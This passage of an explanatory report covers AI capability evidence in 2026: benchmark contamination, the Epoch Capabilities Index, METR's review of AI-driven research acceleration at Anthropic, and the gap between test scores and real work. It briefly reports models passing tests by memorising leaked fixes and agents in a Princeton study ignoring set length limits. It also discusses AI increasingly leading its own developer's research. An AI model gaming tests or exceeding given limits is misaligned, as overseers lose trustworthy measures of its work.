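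Claude's share of the achievement is less clear, since the main account comes from Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes it at length. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about objects that resemble whole numbers but are easier to handle. Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge's idea was to replace it with a chain of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out that the chain needed about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

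An expert chose the direction and a model did much of the work, some of it beyond his ability. In the Erdős test, by contrast, models work alone. One success is not enough to estimate how often a partnership between an expert and a model fails, but it shows that AI systems can solve problems whose answers people don't already know.

Some mathematicians question whether this was mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, was excited but also a little dissatisfied, and observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, much of the work remains. But capability in this report means success on tasks, and the AI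 did produce the proof.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and expert knowledge

Models can learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI benchmarks so that this kind of learning helps as little as possible. In ARC-AGI-3, a model faces small game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments.

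The best model scored 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from tests that ran the same model in different harnesses, the foundation's term for scaffolding. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to a model at each step. An agent playing a long game accumulates a record of moves and results, and how the software stores or condenses that record can determine whether the agent still has what it learned earlier.

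The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, and the foundation uses it that way. The 99.9% figure is closer to what a customer could get by running Astra with OpenAI's own software. The 37-point gap also means a low score on this kind of test may reflect poor record-keeping more than poor reasoning. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are short and self-contained and always have a solution, unlike most unfamiliar situations.

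Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, tests knowledge at the other extreme. The best score has risen from 13.4% at its release to 74.2%, which TecAdmin's roundup lists as Anthropic's reported result for Claude Fable 5.2. The model could use tools to get the new score, so it reflects skill in finding and calculating things as well as knowledge. The exam also gives a model complete, well-posed questions, whereas doctors and lawyers often have to work out what the question is from a patient or client who has left out something important.

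### Leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of AI programming. A model has to fix 500 real bugs from public software projects, and automated tests check each fix. The original programmers' fixes are also public, so a model's training data may include them.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test can require a particular function name that the task description never mentions.

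Those faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired everything correctly could still lose up to 16 points. A model that had seen and memorised the original repair would use the unstated name and pass. Near the top of the scale, a better score may therefore be a sign of memorisation. There is no simple way to correct for this, since nobody knows how much each model has memorised.

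The problem extends beyond programming, as FrontierMath's corrections show. The newsletter thezvi reported in November 2026 that Epoch's reviews of common benchmarks had found severe problems in some. New tests also become outdated quickly. Epoch expects solutions to the Erdős problems to enter training data, so it plans to compare later models only on problems that were still open when those models' training data ended.

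Bad tests can distort a ranking or exaggerate one year's gain, but they can't explain the whole pattern of gains. AI systems have also solved problems that had no known answer, and several of those solutions have passed checkers built to resist cheating.

### Where models remain weak

Writing is the most visible weakness. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, has tried repeatedly to get models to write good prose and finds it very hard. She gave them the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel that was barely, if at all, in their training data. They wrote better when she told them to predict what came next than when she told them to write, because an instruction to write brought out their mannerisms. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, however, calls Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing. Progress has been slower here than in mathematics, probably in part because no checker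 can settle whether prose is good.

Even where AI is strong at mathematics, explanation lags behind. Alpöge said that a full written version of his proof would be unreadable. Rubinstein has been writing an account of its ideas with help from Claude and systems from two other companies. His second draft ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete, because several intermediate results lacked a proof that people could easily follow.

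Models can also be poor judges of what they know. Thezvi reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 tries to identify the author of a text and gives its guess a confidence of 25% or more, it is right 87% of the time, so someone who took the stated confidence at face value would discard many correct answers. In forecasting, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, shortly before Alpöge announced one. It later identified its biggest mistake as not treating the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist. Human forecasters also did badly, and the expected date on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035. A single miss proves little about anyone's skill, but in this case Claude failed to anticipate what a version of itself was about to do.

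The same list should include METR's tests of judgment, in which models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful. Driving may belong there too, though METR's figures for it are from 2025.

There is hardly any evidence about AI capability in much other work. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it compared leave out most of the key skills of both. For example, a nurse has to notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, and a manager has to work out which of two quarrelling colleagues is right. There are no scores for these skills comparable to the 97.6% on Tier 4.

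## Why scores in different fields rise together, and whether the rise is speeding up

There are no good benchmarks for nursing or management, but results in other fields could be a guide to AI progress in them if the same underlying ability drives gains everywhere. If developers have to train each skill separately, a gain in mathematics is little reason to expect one in nursing. Which of these is true also affects whether dangerous abilities arrive along with useful ones.

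### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI measured how closely different benchmarks agree about which models are better. It chose benchmarks so that every pair had at least five models in common, then calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair, which compares the order in which two benchmarks rank the same models. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For example, if a mathematics test ranks five models from first to fifth, and a programming test swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is 0.8.

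The median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. A model's ranking on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its ranking on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

Principal component analysis is another way to study this agreement. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the models differ. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, no single sum would capture much. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and similar in size, so a model that rates high on it tends to do well at everything from science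 questions to code repair.

A component like this is called a general factor. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human test results in 1904. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found one component that was slightly larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and other agent tasks but relatively poor at images and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The other components were no larger than noise.

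### How the Epoch Capabilities Index compares models

Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch can summarise a model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have results on all of them, since the old ones are too easy for new models and many new ones didn't exist when the older models came out. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets round this by estimating the capabilities of the models and the difficulties of the benchmarks together:

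score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for its time horizons, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose model A took only test P and scored 88%, while model B took only test Q and scored 62%. A third model, M, took both and scored 73% on P and 27% on Q. Let *α* be 1 for both tests and set P's difficulty at 0.

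- σ(1) is 0.73, so M's capability is 1.
- σ(−1) is 0.27, so Q's difficulty is 1 higher than M's capability, which makes it 2.
- σ(2) is 0.88, so A's capability is 2.
- σ(0.5) is 0.62, so B's capability is 0.5 above Q's difficulty, or 2.5.

B is more capable than A despite its lower score, because Q is the harder test.

This result depends on the steepness. If *α* were 2 for test Q, the same scores would put Q's difficulty at 1.5 and B's capability at 1.75, below A's. The scores of one model that took both tests aren't enough to determine which value is right. Epoch AI has much more data, because many models have taken many of the same benchmarks, and it gives no general ECI to a model with fewer than four results.

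Epoch sets the index's scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is an equally large improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a large change in the assumed difficulty hardly alters the predicted scores, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI even if it is very skilled in its own field. This makes the index less useful for warning of danger, since a model could be harmful through one skill alone. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index that includes benchmarks the general one leaves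 out.

### Is there one general ability?

One number can summarise a model's scores well even if no single ability produces them. This can happen just because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When old and new models take the same two tests, scores on both will tend to rise together, even if the tests measure unrelated skills.

Suppose two developers each release one model a year for three years, and each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. Models improve so quickly that, in each subject, the lower score in one year beats the higher score from the year before. The rankings in the two subjects are reversed within each year, yet the rank correlation across all six models is 0.83, higher than either of Epoch's medians.

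Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time gives better evidence. Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using one benchmark of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of programming.

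| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The general factor was strongest when developers were mostly building larger versions of the same kind of model. It weakened with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may have appeared, which separates models that search deeply for a solution from those that recall a wide range of facts.

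However, the groups are tiny. Three models can differ along at most two dimensions, so the first component must capture at least half of their variance whatever the tests measure, and for four models the minimum is a third. Krakauer calls such results provisional. They give reason to doubt that the general factor has a fixed strength, but they don't establish how much it has weakened.

Model size could be another common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for scale. Kearns then built a statistical model in which scale raises several separate capabilities, which determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than earlier methods based on scale.

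This explanation doesn't make the general factor less important. If more computing power and data raise scores in every field, including fields that nobody aimed at, then models will gain abilities in different fields together, whether or not "general ability" is the right name for the cause. The conclusion would be different if scores rise together only because developers work on every field at once.

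Epoch AI calls these two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the contingent case, developers work on each skill separately, and all the scores rise because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, fits the contingent case because its skill didn't carry over to anything else. Early language models fit the deep case, since learning to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

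Epoch treats "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic had focused on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Better mathematics from a later Claude model would not settle the question, because the gain could come from either general progress or extra training in mathematics.

In the deep case, a developer could not make a model better at programming without also making it better at breaking into computers. Dangerous abilities would appear whether or not anyone wanted them, and a rising ECI would be a warning. In the contingent case, someone would have to supply data and training tasks for each ability, so developers could leave out the dangerous ones and inspectors could look for them in training plans. But many dangerous abilities are similar to profitable ones. Finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the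 same skill as finding one to exploit it, so training for profitable tasks would produce some dangerous abilities even if skill spread only modestly between similar tasks.

### The step up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. On three (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), a single straight line predicted poorly. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine an exact rate.

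The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. If so, the result supports the contingent view, because skill gained elsewhere carried over too weakly to speed up progress on WeirdML. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

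In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that would be one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's measurements. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores for released models therefore show one increase in speed, in 2024, and no clear sign of another.

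### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI companies also use unreleased models internally. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

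The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Epoch found an earlier speed-up at about the start of that comparison period, so this would be a second acceleration on top of the first.

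The public record looks steadier partly because it leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that are not yet public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

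The estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its measured acceleration an error. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide to its progress.

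Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability better methods get from the same computing power). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

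According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers might have suspected the opposite, because Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and could want to look fast. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

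### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.18. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

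Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, because the sample was small and well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold effect very unlikely, if it means that AI is as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

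A 12-fold speedup on some tasks can still make the whole job only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 hours. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 45 hours. The unassisted work is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because it can't be sped up as much as the others. Waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips could be another.

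Researchers' output can also be estimated from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this means researchers' output more than doubled under all the standard economic models he considered. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes much of it. Others at METR disagree with him.

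Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which it described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges such work would affect the result. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 26% was. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

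### Rising inputs or a feedback loop

Progress can also speed up because companies put more resources into it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth of recent years will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by shifting 9% of its chips from other work. Once the share reaches 50%, shifting all the remaining chips would only double it. This explanation fits the 2024 speed-up well, since reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived at the same time. It fits the later speed-up at Anthropic less well, given METR's finding about training compute. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's time horizons by November.

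Revenue, which pays for computing power, is another growing input. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. The industry's best benchmark score could start rising faster in the same way, if a company that improves faster takes the lead.

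A feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as Good argued in 1965, would have more serious consequences than rising inputs. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether such a loop could sustain itself. That depends on whether research tools improve fast enough to make up for problems getting harder.

Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months, and each new model doubles the speed of research while the next step requires 1.5 times as much work. The second step then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the step before. Any number of steps would fit into four years at that rate, so some other limit would eventually take over. If each new model instead made research only 1.5 times as fast while the next step required twice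 the work, the steps would take 12, 16 and then 21 months. AI would help in both cases, but progress would speed up only in the first, where research speed grows faster than the work required.

A single doubling of speed could come from a feedback loop or from a one-off improvement in tools, after which research would continue at the new, constant pace. To tell which, we need to know whether the rate keeps rising. In a text published in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, and acknowledges that it may have given this too little weight. It also lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, including the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check and the possibility that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

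METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

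## How much test performance carries over to real work

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast starts from benchmark scores. A benchmark task ends when a program marks the answer, but work for an employer or a customer has to produce something people use. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Goals can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

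### From a request to a usable result

When a researcher at an AI company wants its models to answer users faster, someone has to choose which part of the system to work on, tell an AI agent what it needs to know, and check what it produces. The colleagues who maintain the system then have to accept the change and fit it into software that others are changing at the same time. Some of the benefit of AI can be lost at each step.

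People still make most of the choices. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that very little of its coding agents' output was high-level planning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

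In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton University tested how agents make their own research decisions. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their research questions, then gave the questions to agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the directions the agents had proposed impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

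The agent also needs context, such as why last month's attempt failed or which tests are unreliable. A colleague would already know this, but someone has to write it down for an agent. Even written instructions may not be enough. The agents in the Princeton test ignored strict limits on the length of the paper and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it. Agents can also supply context to people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of this troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

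Checking can use up most of the time that an agent saves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes half an hour, checking the result takes another half hour, and if the agent has failed, the researcher does the task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability *q*, the average cost in hours is:

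1 + 3(1 − *q*)

If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegating the task takes the researcher 3.3 hours, which is longer than doing it without the agent. If it succeeds 46% of the time, delegating takes 2.6 hours and saves 13%. At that success rate, the researcher would save 40% if explaining the task and checking the result took only five minutes each. Agents are therefore most useful where people can check their work quickly, which is also where reinforcement learning works best.

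The last two steps, accepting and integrating, involve other people. Agents can write changes faster than colleagues can review them, and a change that works alone may clash with someone else's. OpenAI explains that in AI research, a new idea also needs evaluations to judge it, infrastructure to test it at scale, and a place in a main training run. A failure at any of these points can hold up the rest.

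### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These tasks come from researchers' daily work, so most have no answer key. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures where it could find evidence of the real outcome, and left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. The time a person would have needed is also an estimate. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the November figures use an updated version of the method.

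Success depends heavily on the type of work. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. Monitoring mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, while code for the systems that run models has to work with a lot of other code.

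OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring rose from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. A change in tasks could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

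Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the figures too high for research in general, since work with a clear outcome tends to suit agents. But counting only what agents finish alone understates their usefulness, because an agent that needs one ten-minute correction in a day's work still saves most of the day. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

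### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how far benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80% time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete 80% of the time, using the rule that every five points double the horizon. He then estimates the same horizon for agents doing real tasks at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark-based horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long as the real-task ones.

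Part of this gap comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's data records the times of its own experts, a tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold. The true correction is probably smaller, since ten is the top of the estimated range. Naam accepts that some gap was to be expected but argues that this one is too large for the difference in expertise to explain.

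The messiness of real work could explain much of the remaining gap between test performance and real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. All the tasks can be scored automatically, and none involves dealing with other agents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a horizon based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability. Naam's stricter 80% threshold meets that objection. But agents can fall short of 80% on short tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, though he acknowledges the right adjustment is uncertain.

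A rough calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. It treats OpenAI's two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each group's lower and upper bounds, and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

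Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the range of the data. Even so, the October value of 16 minutes is close to Naam's. If one task in ten were impossible, correcting for this would raise the October value to 26 minutes.

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November update. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam also finds slow growth at 80% between June and October, and concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The growth at 50% is less discouraging, since it suggests that agents began to complete many longer tasks, even though they became little more dependable on short ones. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs the work to be right the first time, and the 50% horizon to someone who can easily check results and try again.

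People who extrapolate from benchmarks can reply that exponential growth would soon close even a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. Five doublings would take 18 months at METR's latest rate, or about two years at one doubling every five months. Closing the gap would take far longer if reliability keeps improving as slowly as the 80% horizon has.

Past progress in mathematics gives some reason to expect a faster rise. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models excel at, because in both, persistence can uncover many results that are easy to reach. He points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, while testing a change to a training method may require an expensive experiment.

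### Documents that experts prefer and projects that clients reject

OpenAI's data come from an unusual workplace, where the staff build the agents they use. Two benchmarks cover a wider range of jobs and score the finished product.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons.

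The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. The best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025.

Both results are older than today's leading models, so neither shows how well AI now does these jobs, but the difference between them is still informative. In GDPval, a model gets a clear brief and the files it needs, and makes a product that an expert can compare with another. A freelance project is usually longer, may require several kinds of software, and can fail because of one corrupted file or missing piece. If a client needs all ten parts of a project and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its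 projects will be acceptable.

Other experiments test agents in real businesses. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match people's general abilities.

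### Faster coding and finished products

Even accepted work has to reach the people who will use it. A common measure of software developers' output is the number of their pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared program. Colleagues decide whether to accept each proposal, but the count doesn't measure whether customers benefit from the change. Developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller proposals.

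OpenAI's researchers contributed code faster in 2026, and in August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI cautions that nobody knows how closely such figures follow research progress. The company's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, which may explain some of the extra experiments.

Faster coding does much less for finished products if the other steps stay slow, and Amdahl's law gives the size of this bottleneck effect. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors, but it applies to any process with steps that follow one another. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by:

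speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to produce a new release, a version of its program for users. Writing code takes 40 of those hours. The other 60 go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and preparing the release. If AI makes coding four times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) = 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43

The team now needs 70 hours per release, so it can produce only 43% more releases in the same time, although it writes code four times as fast.

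After this change, the 60 hours of other work make up 86% of the time per release. If AI also halved the time for that work, the team would need 40 hours per release and work 2.5 times as fast as at the start. Further gains therefore depend mainly on whether AI can help with this other work.

The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. This may be too pessimistic, because agents already help with other steps. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks between August and October. People can also choose projects that need more code once code is quicker to write. But the assumption may be too optimistic if much more new code slows down reviewers, so that the other 60 hours become 80.

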